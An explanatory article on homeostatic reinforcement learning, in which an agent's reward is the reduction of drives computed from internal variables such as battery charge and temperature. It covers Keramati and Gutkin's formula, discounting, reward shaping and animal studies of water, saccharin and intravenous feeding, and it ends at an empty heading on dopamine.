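# Using an agent's internal needs as its reward signal

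## What are needs, drives and rewards in an artificial agent?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. Usually a designer writes the reward for one job, such as 1 for winning a game of backgammon and 0 for losing it. A smaller line of research computes the reward from the agent's own condition. The agent has variables such as battery charge or body temperature, each with a target value, and an action earns reward when it brings those variables closer to their targets. This is called homeostatic reinforcement learning, after homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Neuroscientists use it to explain how animals learn to feed themselves and keep warm. According to *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents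 and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017), it appeals to engineers mainly because an agent with several needs switches between goals naturally.

A robot might have two internal variables, charge and temperature. Its charge is at 50 percent and should be at 80 (a battery ages faster if it is always full). Its temperature is 38 degrees and should be 35. In every time step, the electronics use one point of charge and warm the casing by one degree, whatever the robot does. The robot is next to a charging station and plugs in, which adds six points of charge. The program then computes the reward as the improvement in the robot's condition over the step.

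| | Should be | Before | After plugging in | After waiting instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge (percent) | 80 | 50 | 55 | 49 |
| Temperature (degrees) | 35 | 38 | 39 | 39 |
| Gap in charge | 0 | 30 | 25 | 31 |
| Gap in temperature | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of gaps | 0 | 33 | 29 | 35 |
| Reward | | | 4 | −2 |

Plugging in heated the robot slightly but added a good deal of charge to its battery, so the net reward is positive. Adding percentages to degrees is crude, and a designer can make one gap count for more than the other.

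### The vocabulary

A *state* describes the situation at one step, here the robot's location, sensor readings, charge and temperature. An *action* is anything the robot can choose to do, here plugging in, rolling somewhere else or waiting. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each action, and learning means improving that rule.

The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over time. Most methods shrink later rewards by a *discount factor*, written gamma, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every further step of delay. Suppose the charging station is two steps away, and the robot receives −2 for each step it spends rolling there or waiting. If it sets off, it receives −2 and −2 on the way, then 4, 4 and 4 at the plug. With gamma at 0.9, the return over those five steps is −2 − 1.8 + 3.24 + 2.92 +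 2.62, or about 5. Waiting for five steps gives about −8.2. With gamma at 0, only the next reward counts, so setting off and waiting both score −2 and the robot has no reason to move.

The robot does not have these numbers at the start, so many algorithms learn to predict the return from each state. They then treat a rise in the prediction as if it were a reward (Barto, 2012, *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*). Once the robot has learned to predict a high return from the spot beside the station, a step toward that spot raises the prediction and so acts as a reward, even though the battery is still draining.

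The robot's *internal state* is the set of variables that the reward depends on. The *set point* of a variable is the value at which the corresponding need is fully satisfied, here 80 percent charge and 35 degrees. A *need* is the gap between a variable and its set point. The variable can be below its set point, as this robot's charge is, or above it, as its temperature is. The *drive* is a single number computed from the needs. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) require the drive to be lowest at the set point and to always rise with distance from it. The sum of gaps in the table meets both conditions, as do many other formulas.

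*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) depicts drive as a surface above a plane. The plane has one axis for each internal variable, so each point on it is a possible internal state, and the height of the surface above that point is the drive. The surface is lowest above the set point, and an action earns reward by moving the internal state to where the drive is lower. Terminology varies between papers. Moerland and colleagues use "drive" for the gap between a single variable and its set point, which Yoshida and colleagues call a "need".

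Needs also return after they are met. In the simplest model, which Moerland and colleagues write out as an equation, a variable rises by some amount in each step when the agent consumes the right resource and falls by a small amount in each step when it doesn't. The robot's charge rises by 5 points per step at the plug (6 from the plug, minus the 1 that the electronics use) and falls by 1 point per step away from it. The rate of this fall is the *need growth*, the rate at which a need builds up when nothing relieves it. A gap of 30 points takes 6 steps at the plug to close and 30 steps away from it to reopen. Without need growth, the robot would charge up once, cool down once, and then have nothing more to gain from acting.

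### The body belongs to the environment

Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning show an agent sending actions to its environment, which sends back states and rewards. Taken literally, these diagrams place the source of reward outside the agent, which doesn't fit a robot that computes its reward from its own battery gauge.

Barto, one of the founders of the field, insists that "agent" means only the component that learns from reward, and the trouble comes from taking it to mean the whole robot. Everything outside that component, including the rest of the robot's body, is its environment. The usual rule is that whatever the learner cannot change at will lies outside it. The robot's learner cannot simply set the battery's charge to 80, because it first has to drive the robot to the station. The battery is therefore part of the environment, as the station is.

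*Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills* (Barto, Singh and Chentanez, 2004) redrew the diagram to make this visible, and *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Barto and Şimşek, 2005) reused the new version. Both papers start from the standard picture, in which a component called the "critic" sits in the environment and supplies the reward. They then divide the environment into an external environment, which is the world outside the casing, and an internal environment, which is everything inside the casing except the learner. The critic is part of the internal environment. A shaded box labelled "organism" surrounds the learner and the internal environment.

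If we replace the organism with the robot, a step begins when the learner issues the decision "plug in". The internal environment, which includes the motor controllers and the rest of the machinery, turns this decision into an action in the world. Current flows, and the gauge inside the casing now reads 55. The critic compares the new readings with the old ones and sends the learner a reward of 4. The learner also receives the new state.

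The new diagram doesn't alter the mathematics, because it only adds structure to the old one, but it does change what a designer has to build. Barto and colleagues observe that designers usually, in effect, make a new motivational system by hand for every problem, whereas an organism's motivational system should not need redesigning each time the problem changes. The diagram also makes all reward internal. Even a pat on the head has to pass through the senses and the critic before it acts as a reward, though whether that makes it "intrinsic" is disputed.

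Yoshida and colleagues warn that the line between an agent and its environment is often hard to define, and Barto allows for actions that stay inside the body, such as secreting a hormone or adjusting a processing parameter. In most homeostatic agents, though, the learner can change its internal state only by acting in the outside world, for example by going to where the food is to reduce its hunger.

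### Where the idea came from

In the 1920s and early 1930s, the physiologist Walter Cannon described homeostasis, in which the body acts to bring a vital variable back when it leaves the range that keeps an animal alive. Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, built a theory of learning on this idea. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), Hull claimed that an act becomes more likely in a given situation when a reduction in need closely follows it. For example, if a hungry rat presses a lever and receives food that reduces its hunger, it is more likely to press the lever next time. A stimulus that regularly comes before such a reduction becomes a reward itself. Hull called this secondary reinforcement, and Barto sees its counterpart in the learned predictions of return described above.

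Hull never quite settled what must diminish for reinforcement to occur. Gondra (2006), in *El refuerzo en los Principios de conducta de Clark L. Hull*, examined Hull's notebooks and his 1943 book and found inconsistent versions of the law. On page 71 of the book, the need itself must diminish. On page 80, it is the bodily signal of the need, such as hunger pangs, and in the formal postulate on page 178 it is the need again. One difficulty with requiring the need to diminish was that digestion takes time, so food cannot remove the need at the moment the rat is learning. By 1949, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, Hull had chosen the signal.

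Hull's drive also differed from the drive in today's formulas. It was a general energiser that multiplied the strength of a habit, so a hungrier animal did what it had learned with more force. It did not always grow with the need. By Hull's figures, the drive from food deprivation peaks after about 59 hours and then declines, because starvation weakens the animal. Under another of the 1949 postulates, reinforcement has less effect the longer it is delayed, which is how a discount factor treats delayed rewards now.

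Much of the theory did not survive. Hunger and thirst seem to select the kinds of behaviour that suit them rather than energise behaviour indiscriminately, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary*, from a textbook on learning. In 1959 the psychologist Robert White reviewed evidence that animals explore and manipulate things even when they have no hunger or thirst to relieve, which bodily drives could not explain. Engineers kept the narrower claim that reducing a drive is rewarding. Barto notes that drive reduction is a common way to connect a learning algorithm to a motivational system, whatever its standing as psychology.

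Artificial agents with needs of this kind appeared in the 1990s. *Creatures* (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996) described a commercial computer game whose simulated animals could learn and had an artificial biochemistry. In 1997, the computer scientist Lola Cañamero built agents with drives, though without reinforcement learning. *Emotion-triggered Learning for Autonomous Robots* (Gadanho and Hallam, 1998) used reinforcement learning in a simulated robot. According to Moerland and colleagues, the robot's hunger rose with each step without resources, its pain with collisions, its restlessness with lack of progress, and its temperature with heavy motor use. The program derived simple emotions from these variables, and Gadanho and Hallam concluded that emotions can help a robot detect which events matter for learning. In 2011, Keramati and Gutkin provided a general mathematical treatment by combining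 Hull's account of reward with the theory of reinforcement learning.

### Why the agent must observe its needs

If the robot instead arrives at the station with its charge already at 80 and plugs in as before, its charge ends the step at 85, five points too high, and its temperature rises from 38 to 39. The sum of the gaps rises from 3 to 9, so the reward is −6. When the robot was low on charge, the same six points from the plug earned a reward of 4. Yoshida and colleagues describe the equivalent for food, where a nutrient that rewards a hungry organism penalises one that is already full.

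Now suppose the learner receives its location as input but not its gauge readings. Half of its visits to the station happen at a charge of 50 and half at 80. Counting only the immediate reward, plugging in yields −1 on average and waiting yields −2, so the robot learns to plug in every time, even at 80, when this does harm. A learner that also receives the charge as input plugs in at 50, waits at 80, and gets an average reward of +1. More training will not help the first learner, because its inputs contain no information about the charge.

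For this reason Keramati and Gutkin have the agent learn over internal and external states together, and Barto writes the state as a pair, one part for the body and one for the world. This makes the learning problem larger. If charge and temperature each have ten levels, every location in the world becomes a hundred different states. Moerland and colleagues mention that the problem can be kept smaller by showing the learner only the most pressing need and learning separate values for each need. But a robot that registers only "low charge" cannot tell whether charging would overheat it.

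Animals plainly use such information, but it is less clear how they get it. Barto describes a 1971 experiment in which the psychologist Mollenauer trained hungry rats to run down an alley for food, then tested some of them when they were full. The full rats ran more slowly at once, before they could learn in the alley that food is worth less to a full rat. A simple learner that stores values in a table could not do this, because it has to try the food in each state first. In other experiments, animals seem to behave more like this simple learner. A motivational state affects their learned behaviour only if they have had a chance to learn what the reward is worth in that state, according to Oxford University Press. Mollenauer's rats may have already had that chance, by eating when full earlier in their lives. An artificial agent starts with no such history, so its training has to include full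 states as well as empty ones.

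## How does satisfying a drive become a reward?

The robot described earlier received a reward of 4 for plugging in, because its gaps added up to 33 before the step and 29 after it. A plain sum is only one way to combine needs into a drive. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) proposed a formula with two adjustable numbers, n and m, that covers many others:

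D = (gap₁ⁿ + gap₂ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so too hot and too cold count alike. The program raises every gap to the power n, adds up the results and takes the m-th root. The reward for a step is then a subtraction:

reward = D before the step − D after the step

With n and m both at 1, D is the sum of gaps. With both at 2, it is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the internal state to the set point. The robot's drive is then √(30² + 3²), or 30.15, before it plugs in and √(25² + 4²), or 25.32, after. The reward is 4.83 instead of 4, because a straight-line distance depends mostly on the largest gap and the extra degree of heat hardly affects it. Researchers still use the formula. For example, *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression* uses it to model how appetite changes in depression.

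### How n and m shape a single reward

One unit of charge here is ten percentage points, so a robot at 30 percent has a gap of 5. The table gives the reward for one unit of charge under five choices of n and m. In the last column, the robot also has a second need of 2, such as two degrees of excess heat, which charging does not affect.

| n | m | Gap goes from 1 to 0 | Gap goes from 5 to 4 | Gap goes from 1 to 0, with another need of 2 |
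|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

Keramati and Gutkin wanted the reward to have four properties that psychologists have observed in animals. The reward has all four when n = 4 and m = 2. With these values, the drive from a single need is the square of its gap.

Larger outcomes give larger rewards until they reach the set point. From a gap of 5, one unit of charge gives a reward of 25 − 16 = 9, two units give 16, three give 21, four give 24 and five give 25. A sixth unit would overshoot the set point and reduce the total to 24. Keramati and Gutkin support the rising part of this curve with experiments in which a rat must press a lever more times for each portion of food than for the last. Rats keep going for longer when the portions are bigger. The falling part is a prediction of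 the theory.

Deprivation raises the reward. An agent that gains one unit of charge receives a reward of 1 when the gap is 1 and 9 when the gap is 5. Similarly, hungrier rats press a lever for longer before they give up.

An unmet need reduces the reward for satisfying a different one. If charge is the robot's only need, closing a gap of 1 takes the drive from 1 to 0 and gives a reward of 1. If the robot also has an unmet need of 2, closing the same gap takes the drive from √(1 + 16), about 4.12, to √16, which is 4, and the reward is about 0.12. Similarly, thirst makes animals work less for food, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to goods such as cake and coffee, each of which is worth less without the other.

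The last property is risk aversion. At a gap of 5, two guaranteed units earn 16. A coin toss between nothing and four units also supplies two units on average, but it earns either 0 or 24, an average of 12. The agent prefers the guaranteed units because each further unit earns less than the one before. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could stay in either of two compartments. Both supplied, on average, exactly the energy the agent spent, but one supplied it erratically. The agent learned to prefer the steady compartment. Keramati and Gutkin warn against extending this result to money, because the body has no set point for it.

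A little calculus shows which values of n and m are responsible. Write g for the gap that the outcome reduces and S for the contribution of all other needs, so that D = (gⁿ + S)^(1/m). Deprivation raises the reward if D gets steeper as g grows, and the same steepening makes the agent risk-averse. D gets steeper when

(n/m − 1) × gⁿ + (n − 1) × S

is positive. If n is greater than m and m is greater than 1, neither part of this expression can be negative and the first is always positive. Suppression depends on m alone. A root above the first flattens out, so removing the same amount from a large total changes the root less than removing it from a small one. With m = 1 there is no root and the needs don't interact, as the third row of the table shows. The condition for all four properties is therefore n > m > 1.

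The published papers disagree on this condition. The 2011 paper requires m > n > 2, but in the last row of the table, which meets that condition, a hungry agent earns less from a meal than a nearly full one does. The 2014 paper states the condition correctly, but it wrongly describes m = n = 1 as Euclidean distance and prints the inequality for suppression with the wrong sign, which would mean that other needs raise the reward. Yoshida and colleagues print m > n > 1, which is equivalent to the 2014 condition because m is the power in their formula.

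A reviewer of Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper objected that free parameters such as n and m weaken its claim to explain behaviour as optimal, because a modeller can tune them to fit the data. The formula also treats all needs alike, so a designer who wants charge to count for more than temperature has to add weights.

### What the rewards add up to

An agent maximises its return, so what matters is how these rewards add up over time. Call the successive drives D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on. The return is

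(D₀ − D₁) + gamma × (D₁ − D₂) + gamma² × (D₂ − D₃) + …

D₁ appears twice, once subtracted in full and once added back after multiplication by gamma. What remains of it is −(1 − gamma) × D₁. The same happens to D₂ one step later, and to every drive after that. Only D₀ appears once. So

return = D₀ − (1 − gamma) × (D₁ + gamma × D₂ + gamma² × D₃ + …)

The sum in the last brackets is the discounted total of all later drives, which measures how far the agent strays from its set point and for how long. The agent cannot change D₀, its starting drive. If gamma is below 1, the only way to raise the return is to lower the discounted total. Maximising the drive-reduction reward is therefore the same as minimising discounted deviation from the set point, which is Keramati and Gutkin's central theorem.

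Suppose a robot starts with a drive of 4 and gamma is 0.9. If it charges at once, its drives are 4, 0, 0, its rewards are 4 and 0, and its return is 4. If it waits one step first, its drives are 4, 4, 0, its rewards are 0 and 4, and its return is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The formula also gives 4 − 0.1 × 4 = 3.6.

A drive is never negative, so the return cannot exceed D₀. An agent that starts at its set point can therefore get a return of at most zero, so it cannot gain by draining its battery to recharge it. For example, a robot whose drive goes from 0 to 4 and back to 0 first loses 4 and then regains 3.6, for a return of −0.4. The cap also matters for agents that tamper with their own gauges.

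Keramati and Gutkin prove the theorem for paths that end at the set point. It also holds for paths that never end, as long as the drive stays bounded. If the program stops the robot away from the set point, no later step adds the last drive back, so it counts in full. The return is then the same as if the robot had stayed at that drive forever.

The proof uses almost nothing specific to needs, so the cancellation would work for any quantity attached to the agent's state, such as its distance from a charging station or the number of dirty plates in a kitchen. Another reviewer made the related point that the equivalence follows from how Keramati and Gutkin define drive, so it cannot show that animals actually seek physiological stability. This matters less to an engineer, because the theorem guarantees that a learner that maximises the reward will keep D low. The engineer still has to make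 sure that a low D is desirable.

### Why gamma has to be below 1

If gamma is 1, the factor (1 − gamma) is zero, so the return for a path that stops is just the first drive minus the last. Waiting then doesn't lower the return, and the drive sequences 4, 0, 0 and 4, 4, 0 both return 4. A path on which the robot nearly destroyed its battery before charging would also return 4.

Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with a walk on a hill, where height stands for drive and the walker's drop-off and pick-up points are fixed. A walker who cares more about the near future goes down at once, stays at the bottom as long as possible, and climbs back at the end. Keramati and Gutkin then mistakenly write that without discounting (gamma = 1), the summed height depends only on the two end points. A walker who lingers on a ridge still adds up more height than one who lingers in the valley. The total reward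 is the sum of the descents minus the sum of the climbs, which does depend only on the end points, so without discounting the reward stops tracking deviation.

Discounting also affects the order in which an agent does things. Suppose a robot with a drive of 4 has to do two jobs, one that lowers its drive by 4 and one that raises it by 4. Doing the helpful job first gives drives of 4, 0, 4 and a return of 4 − 3.6 = 0.4. The other order gives drives of 4, 8, 4 and a return of −0.4. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals will choose the first order too.

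A discounting agent can still accept a loss now to avoid a bigger one later. Suppose the robot is at its set point and gets a signal that a cold draught will lower its temperature by three degrees. Its heater will restore the temperature one step after that. With n = 4 and m = 2, doing nothing leads to drives of 0, 9 and 0 over the next three steps, while warming up by one degree first leads to 1, 4 and 0. The returns are −0.81 and −0.46, so the robot should warm up, even though the immediate reward for this is −1. Rats learn something similar. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, rats received a cue before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature faded over eight days. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal.

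Gamma determines how strongly the return penalises delay. When gamma is 0.99, the robot that waits one step before charging gets a return of 3.96 instead of 4, a difference of only 1 percent of the drive. Raising gamma to make an agent more far-sighted therefore also weakens its preference for meeting its needs quickly.

Keramati and Gutkin first presented their argument as an explanation of why animals discount the future. A reviewer called this bizarre, arguing that a body that reaches 45 degrees cannot come back to 37, so an animal doesn't need discounting to rule out that path. The reviewer found the unpredictability of the future a more plausible explanation. In reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation, but kept the mathematical point that without discounting, maximising reward no longer protects the set point.

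They also ran a simulation to show that an agent can learn to avoid lethal states without visiting them. The agent had one internal variable, which it could raise or lower by one unit per step, and it started 30 units from the set point, having learned nothing yet. To stray far, it would have to make a long run of wrong moves, which is unlikely by chance, and each wrong move makes the agent less inclined to repeat it. In a million steps, the agent never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 steps each, the furthest strayed 61 units. The distance was limited even when gamma was 0 or 1. But this agent could undo every move with the next one, which a body at 45 degrees cannot do. Extreme states in the simulation are unlikely but still possible, and whether 61 units is safe depends on where the lethal level lies.

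### The link to reward shaping

Engineers had already studied rewards based on differences for another purpose. When a task reward is rare, an agent may take very long to find it, so designers add small rewards for progress. This method, called reward shaping, can teach the agent unintended behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides, quotes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle was rewarded for driving towards a goal but not penalised for driving away from it. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

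*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number, its potential, and adds

gamma × potential after the step − potential before the step

to the task reward. Driving away from the goal then costs what driving towards it earned. Over a whole path the additions cancel, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state. The best policies with the shaping reward are therefore the best policies without it.

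A low drive is good, so the natural potential is minus the drive. The shaping reward is then D before the step minus gamma × D after it. This differs from the drive-reduction reward only by the factor gamma, but that factor makes the return the same whatever the agent does. On its own, the standard shaping reward therefore gives a far-sighted agent no reason to prefer one action over another. With gamma at 0.9, a robot whose drive goes 4, 0, 0 receives 4 and then 0, for a return of 4. If its drive goes 4, 4, 0, it receives 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 and then 4, which is discounted to 3.6, so the return is again 4. A robot that never charges and stays at a drive of 4 receives 0.4 at every step, and over an endless life the discounted rewards also add up to 4.

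Some algebra shows what the drive-reduction reward adds:

D before − D after = (D before − gamma × D after) − (1 − gamma) × D after

The first part on the right is pure shaping. The second is a small penalty at every step, equal to (1 − gamma) times the drive, and it is the only part that affects which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any addition to a task reward that lacks their form may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the problem. Drive reduction lacks this form, so a designer who adds it to a task reward should expect the robot to give up some of its task to keep its needs low.

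The shaping part still affects how the agent learns. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several common algorithms, a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose initial predictions equal the potential. For the robot, drive-reduction reward is therefore equivalent to the small penalty plus an initial prediction of minus the current drive. This prediction would be correct if the drive never changed, and the learner improves it with experience.

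*“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (Dayan, 2022) applies the idea of shaping to animals. An animal's environment doesn't label food as good, so on this reading there is no external reward, only a shaping function that evolution has supplied. Taken literally, this runs into the problem above, because shaping without any external reward leaves every policy equally good. Shaping could still guide an animal that looks only a little way ahead. In the example, charging at once earns 4 on the first step and waiting earns 0.4, so a short-sighted learner would charge.

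*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on shaping rewards that are simpler than potential-based ones but can change the best policy.

### Other ways to reward a need

The simplest alternative is to give the robot a reward of minus its drive at every step. If the robot's life never ends, this reward ranks all policies exactly as drive reduction does, because the two rewards differ only by shaping and a constant factor. But when the robot lowers its drive from 4 to 3, it receives +1 under drive reduction and −3 under this scheme, where it has to discover that −3 was good by comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several reward definitions from earlier work, and the difference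 in drive performed best.

The two schemes also differ if the agent can end its own run. Suppose the drive is the gap between a robot's charge and a target of 80 percent, in units of 10 percentage points, so the drive is 2 at 60 percent charge and 8 when the battery is flat. Suppose also that the robot cannot find a charger and the program stops when the battery is flat. If the reward is minus the drive and gamma is 0.9, staying at 60 percent forever gives a return of −20, while running the battery flat in a single step gives −8, so the robot does better by shutting itself down. Under drive reduction, staying at 60 percent gives 0 and running flat gives −6. Drive reduction counts the last drive as if it went on forever, so the robot cannot avoid the penalty for an unmet need by stopping.

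Several older models calculate reward by multiplying the size of an outcome by the level of deprivation. Keramati and Gutkin show that this approximates drive reduction when outcomes are small. For larger outcomes it overstates the reward, because it doesn't account for the need shrinking during the meal, and it captures neither risk aversion nor the suppression of one need by another. If the agent receives no penalty for becoming hungry, this reward also encourages it to starve before eating. Suppose that a need grows by 1 per step. An agent that eats one unit at every step earns 1 × 1 each time, or 5 over five steps. An agent that waits until the need is 5 and then eats five units at once earns 25. A drive-reduction reward subtracts each increase in the need from the return as it happens, so waiting brings no such gain.

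A more radical option is to drop the set point and reward survival directly. *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (Yoshida, 2018) defines the agent's objective as the probability of surviving over many steps and derives a reward from it. Simulated agents with this reward learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their internal variables stable. The probability of surviving several steps is the product of the chances of surviving each one, so an agent with a 95 percent chance at each of two steps has a 90.25 percent chance of surviving both. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a designer could in principle reward the logarithm of the survival chance at each step. This reward resembles the negative of the drive, with danger in place of distance from a set point.

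This would settle how to weigh needs against each other, since each need would matter exactly as much as it threatens survival. But the designer would have to know how dangerous each internal state is, and many things a robot should regulate, such as the wear on its battery, will not disable it soon. Keramati and Gutkin also connect drive to probability, but they suggest that an organism's drive reflects how rarely its species occupies a given internal state, with higher drive in rarer states. This is a separate claim, because a state can be rare without being deadly.

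### Needs that grow while the agent does nothing

In Keramati and Gutkin's equations, the internal state changes only when the agent receives an outcome, so needs don't grow between outcomes. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) and *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) both call this a limitation of the theory, and the 2024 paper says that the older theory treats homeostasis as a one-off episode. Their agents' bodies drift away from the set point whenever the agents do nothing.

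The criticism fits the equations themselves better than the way researchers use them. In Keramati and Gutkin's own simulation of risk, the agent already spent energy at every step. Yoshida (2025) uses an agent whose energy falls by 0.05 per step and rises by 0.12 whenever it eats, so it has to eat on five steps out of every twelve to break even. The return formula also holds whatever causes the drive to change. Suppose a robot starts at its set point, its need grows by 1 on one step, and it relieves that need on the next, over and over. Its rewards alternate between −1 and 1. With gamma at 0.9, its return is about −0.53, which is also what the formula gives. Once an agent with growing needs is at its set point, the best it can do is keep its losses small.

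Continuous time does solve a different problem. In the step-by-step theory, gamma discounts each action by the same factor, whether the action takes a second or an hour. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues let gamma discount elapsed time instead. The reward at each moment is the rate at which the drive is falling, and the return becomes

return = D₀ + ln(gamma) × (discounted drive, summed continuously over time)

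The natural logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the continuous formula is again the starting drive minus a penalty for later deviation. For a gamma of 0.9, the logarithm is −0.105, close to the −0.1 in the stepwise formula. If the drive stays at 4 for one unit of time and then drops to 0, both formulas give 3.6.

The continuous version also needs a different learning method, because standard algorithms that learn a value for each action become unreliable when time steps are very short. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues train one neural network to learn how the agent's body and surroundings respond to its actions, and another to predict the discounted total of future drives from the current state. The agent has its drive formula from the start. It usually picks the action that best combines a low immediate drive with a falling prediction of future drives, and it sometimes acts at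 random to explore. An agent trained this way learned where the resources were in a small simulated world and which of them it needed.

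## Does the reward follow the need itself or an estimate of it?

The robot's gauge shows the effect of charging within one time step, but bodies respond more slowly. Drinking quenches thirst within seconds, although the body takes 15 to 30 minutes to start absorbing the water, according to *Neural architecture underlying thirst regulation* (Augustine, 2019). A reward equal to the real fall in drive would arrive long after the drink and reinforce whatever the animal was doing by then. Hull had faced the same problem with digestion.

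Keramati and Gutkin get around it by letting the animal predict the relief. The taste and smell of food or water provide an estimate of its effect on the body, which the animal has either learned or inherited. The reward uses this sensed effect:

reward = D(internal state) − D(internal state + sensed effect)

The internal state then changes by the real effect, regardless of what the animal sensed. The table applies this to a thirsty animal with a gap of 5, using the version of the formula where the drive from a single need is the gap squared.

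| One unit of | Sensed effect | Real effect | Reward | Real fall in drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water by mouth | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Water, half by mouth and half by stomach tube | 0.5 | 1 | 4.75 | 9 |
| Water by stomach tube | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| A drink that tastes like water but doesn't hydrate | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

### Water by mouth and water by tube

Keramati and Gutkin applied the rule to an older experiment with two groups of thirsty animals. Both groups first learned to peck a green key for water, which they drank. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and added a yellow one. Pecking the yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and the same amount straight into the stomach in the other.

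Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. The mouth group switched to the yellow key, pecked it more and more, then slowed down and stopped. The stomach group never switched to it. In another test, the experimenters divided the water between the mouth and the stomach in different proportions, and the animals stopped after the same total amount each time. The route therefore determined whether water was rewarding, but not how much was enough.

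In the simulation, each agent learns how much water to expect from each key and computes the reward from that expectation and its current thirst. The expectation for the green key falls to zero. For the yellow key, it rises towards one unit in the mouth group, so pecking increases. As the agent approaches its set point, each unit reduces the drive less, so pecking declines. An ordinary reinforcement learner with a fixed reward would reproduce only the increase in pecking, while a thermostat-like regulator would reproduce only the decline. When half the water goes in by each route, the expectation settles at 0.5 units. The agent pecks more slowly but still stops at the same total, because its real internal state determines when it has had enough. Keramati and Gutkin predict that real animals will also reach satiety sooner when more of the water goes through the mouth.

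Keramati and Gutkin set the sensed effect of stomach water to zero by hand, so the model's success in reproducing the stomach group's failure to learn is weak support for it. It is more impressive that a single rule makes reward, but not satiation, depend on the water's route.

### Saccharin and intravenous food

Two findings seriously weakened Hull's theory. Sheffield, Roby and Campbell showed that saccharin rewards rats even though it has no calories, as Hamm, Laferrère and colleagues (2024) recount in *Responsiveness and Reliability of a Sipping Device to Measure Motivation*. Food injected into a vein, by contrast, meets the need but doesn't act as a reward.

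Food delivered directly to the stomach is an intermediate case. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes studies in which rats would not press a bar for it, and others in which they pressed for only about 30 percent of their normal calories. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where they expected milk to be delivered to the stomach but ran to one where they could drink it.

Keramati and Gutkin reply that the animal overestimates what saccharin will do for it and has no estimate for intravenous food. But this reply can fit any result unless other evidence constrains the estimate. If something rewards without feeding, one can say the estimate was too high, and if something feeds without rewarding, one can say it was too low.

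If experience shapes the estimate, a flavour that precedes real nourishment should gain value. In 1968 Garvin Holman gave hungry rats a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes and then put food into their stomachs, and the rats came to prefer that flavour, as Sclafani (2016) recounts in *Ingestive Classics*. Animals also learn to avoid a new flavour when illness follows it, even after a delay. Carter (2025) describes this form of learning as unusual because it can link events so far apart in time.

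By the same logic, saccharin should lose its value once an animal finds that no calories follow. The evidence on this is mixed. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes a study in which rats pressed a bar for saccharin together with stomach feeding but for neither alone, which suggests that saccharin kept its value only when food came with it. But *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion* reports that when food-restricted rats chose between saccharin and glucose over blocks of five days, their preference for saccharin grew, even as the experimenters made the glucose more concentrated. An inherited estimate that experience cannot correct would explain this, but it would be hard to distinguish from a plain liking for sweetness.

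If saccharin is rewarding because it seems to relieve hunger, it should be worth much more to a hungry rat than to a full one, and a completely full rat should find it unpleasant. Hamm and colleagues cite an experiment in which deprived and non-deprived rats pressed at similar rates for saccharin, which counts against this explanation. In their own experiment, participants sucked a sweet drink through a straw and then spat it out. Each further sip took three more seconds of suction. People in the control group still worked harder for the sweet drink than for an unsweetened one, even though they knew they would not swallow any of it.

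*The Neural Basis of Pre-gastric Satiation*, a dissertation from the University of California, San Francisco, found that rats' satiation before food reaches the stomach depends on detecting calories in the mouth, and that sweetness alone is not enough. If the reward system received the same information, it should not overestimate saccharin's nutritional value.

Another formula from Keramati and Gutkin fits these results better. To explain overeating, they add a taste bonus, T, that doesn't depend on need. When the gap is zero, eating one more unit raises the drive by 1, and the next unit raises it by 3. With T at 5, the agent still earns 4 and 2 for those units, and nothing for the third. In their simulation, an agent given ordinary food settled at its set point, while one given tastier food with the same calories settled above it. The bonus could explain why full rats work for saccharin,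 but it also means that part of the reward has nothing to do with needs.

The missing estimate is a better explanation of how intravenous food affects reward, but satiation is harder to explain. Dogs that received their full daily calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. If real calories changed the internal state as the formula assumes, the dogs should have found further food punishing. Only the total mattered for water, but that result doesn't seem to carry over to food that bypasses the gut.

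### What dopamine responds to

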